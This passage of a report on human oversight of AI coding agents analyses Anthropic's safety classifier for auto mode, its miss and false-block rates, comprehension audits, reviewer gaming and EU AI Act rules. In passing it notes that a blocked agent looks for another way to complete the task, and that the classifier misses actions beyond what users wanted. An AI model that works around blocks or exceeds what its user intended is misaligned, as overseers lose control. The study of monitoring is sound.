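The Apollo result is the best evidence on whether the classifier can be improved. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples used to strengthen it.

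The 720 failed attacks are a weaker test of the classifier, because fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded even when Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's newest models without these safeguards.

The figures from real sessions are closest to ordinary use, but users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If each mode had 63 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto sessions, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic gives no flagging rates that would rule this out.

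The makers of an automated reviewer are under pressure to let more actions through. The classifier has a quick first stage and a more careful second stage that rechecks whatever the first one stopped. On its own, the first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong stops to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

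Auto mode can also increase the load on other reviewers. Among business customers who adopted it, users submitted about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive developers anyway. If auto mode caused the increase, a team that used to receive 400 pull requests would now receive 500, and in the small model its escaped errors would rise from 6 to 11 a week.

### When people see only the exceptions

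Suppose one agent action in a thousand is dangerous, and a classifier catches 83% of the dangerous actions and wrongly stops 0.4% of the rest. Out of 10,000 actions, it stops about 8 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only those 48 would find that about one in six was dangerous, compared with one in a thousand if they reviewed everything. That should make it much easier to stay attentive.

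Claude Code users usually see even less than this. A blocked agent normally looks for another way to do the task, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If 0.4% of actions are blocked by mistake, it would take about 5,000 actions to reach twenty mistaken blocks. A user who has approved nothing for days may then have to work out why an agent is stuck partway through a long task.

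When reviewers handle only exceptions, their skill probably suffers more than their attention. As in Bainbridge's irony of automation, they keep the hardest cases and lose the routine ones from which they learned what normal work looks like. Exceptions also take longer, so an organisation that plans 30 minutes for each may need an hour. Nobody seems to have measured how reviewers' skills change over a year of handling only exceptions.

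Reviewers could keep some routine cases, chosen at random, and follow them from start to finish. This would give them useful practice, but it would be a poor way to find what the classifier missed. In the example, the classifier let through about 1.7 dangerous actions among nearly 10,000, so a reviewer would have to read about 6,000 approved actions, on average, to find one. Measuring such rare misses with planted attacks like Apollo's takes far less reviewing.

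### Auditing whether staff understand the work

AI now writes most of the code at AI companies, and their staff may stop understanding the code they approve. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of this in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

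| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no sign of AI | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a human review | about 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier level for ordinary pull requests and to 36% for AI-assisted ones. Much of the fall comes from longer changes, though Bodkin and colleagues regard it as a sign of declining attention. By their counts, the average reviewed pull request without signs of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.5 to 1.1. AI-assisted ones averaged about 770 lines and also received 1.1 comments. Reviewers seem to write about as much on a long change as on a short one. Some of the extra lines may also be in automatically generated files that nobody would read anyway.

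The paper treats 42 accounts separately because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% in June 2026, so most of the fall came from changes in the set of active repositories.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then call those people at short notice to a meeting of about 90 minutes. The staff would have to explain the design, the code and the results without an AI answering for them. At least one of them would have to understand each important aspect. They would not have to explain why a neural network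 behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.

The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until its staff understood that work, and repeated fails would lead to stricter limits. The threat of a pause directly counters the capability trap by giving managers a reason to leave time for learning. Bodkin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully.

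If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But finding one is weak evidence of how common failures are, because 17 audits would also find at least one 58% of the time if the rate were only 5%.

A pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit. No company has tried it yet. Staff might study the work just before the meeting, so notice would be short and auditors would look for evidence that staff understood the work when they approved it. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access may hesitate to stop a release. They may also use AI to prepare, so their own understanding could decline in the same way. Bodkin and colleagues want a review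 board to watch for this.

### Paying for the measures

A team with 200 hours a week might spend 20 on unaided work, 6 on planted errors and 10 on re-examining a random sample. That leaves 164 hours, enough for 328 careful reviews instead of 400, before allowing time for any repairs. If output stays at 400, the reviewers will have to hurry, so the organisation should limit output or add staff before it introduces the other measures.

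Some changes take hardly any reviewer time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people not review outputs whose approval benefits them, and that managers remove targets for volume. At the company that set out to double its output, dropping the target for merged pull requests would have taken no reviewer time, though its managers would presumably have seen slower growth as a drawback.

### Early indicators and how people can game them

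A measure of review can stop being useful once people are rewarded for scoring well on it (Goodhart's law). Some airports, for example, reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted images. Each indicator below therefore needs a second measurement that is harder to manipulate in the same way.

| Indicator | Early sign of decay | How people can game it | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|---|
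| Minutes per item | Falls although items are no simpler | Leave the item open while doing something else | Planted errors caught |
| Silent approvals | Make up a growing share | Write "looks good", or have an AI write the comment | Whether a sample of comments refers to real problems |
| Planted errors caught | Falls | Reject more of everything, or warn colleagues about the plants | Sound outputs rejected |
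| Hours spent on repair | Rise faster than output | Record repairs as new work, or postpone them | Number and age of known faults |
| Unbroken runs of approvals | Get longer | Reject something trivial now and then | A second review of items from long runs |
| Hours of unaided work | Cancelled in busy weeks | Use the AI anyway | A short test without AI |

For example, a reviewer who catches 60% of planted errors could raise that score to 68%, without reading more carefully, by rejecting a random fifth of the outputs they would otherwise approve. They would also reject at least a fifth of the sound outputs, so the trick would be obvious to anyone who also counted those rejections.

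The time between submission and approval is a bad substitute for the minutes spent reviewing each item, because it includes the wait in the queue. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the trends in their own approval rates alongside the defects found later in what they approved.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest measuring how staff work with agents, such as how precisely they specify a task, how often they question the result and how long they inspect it. Staff could game these measures too, by asking an agent questions and ignoring the answers. Managers can reduce the temptation by using the figures to decide how much work a team can take on, rather than to set individual bonuses.

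Firefighting should first appear as an increase in the hours spent on repairs, while habituation may first appear as an increase in approvals given without comment. An organisation that tracks only one of these indicators could miss the other process or choose the wrong remedy.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

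These rules do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were missing, and by October only one had been published, on quality management. The amendment kept the Act's risk-based approach, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. Writing software does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk, so the rules will mostly not cover ordinary code review.

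Article 14 sets no limit on how many outputs one person may oversee and no minimum time for each. Naito observes that it presumes reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve, and Bodkin and colleagues add that it doesn't specify how much they must understand. A court could still decide that oversight isn't effective, or that overseers lack the necessary support, if they have ten seconds per case.

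It comes closer to addressing decay, since it requires oversight to be effective for as long as the system is in use, and automation bias can make oversight fail. But it doesn't require anyone to retest the overseers after the first month. European rules for airport screening are more specific. They limit how long a screener may work without a change of task, and require extra training for anyone who scores below a threshold on planted images.
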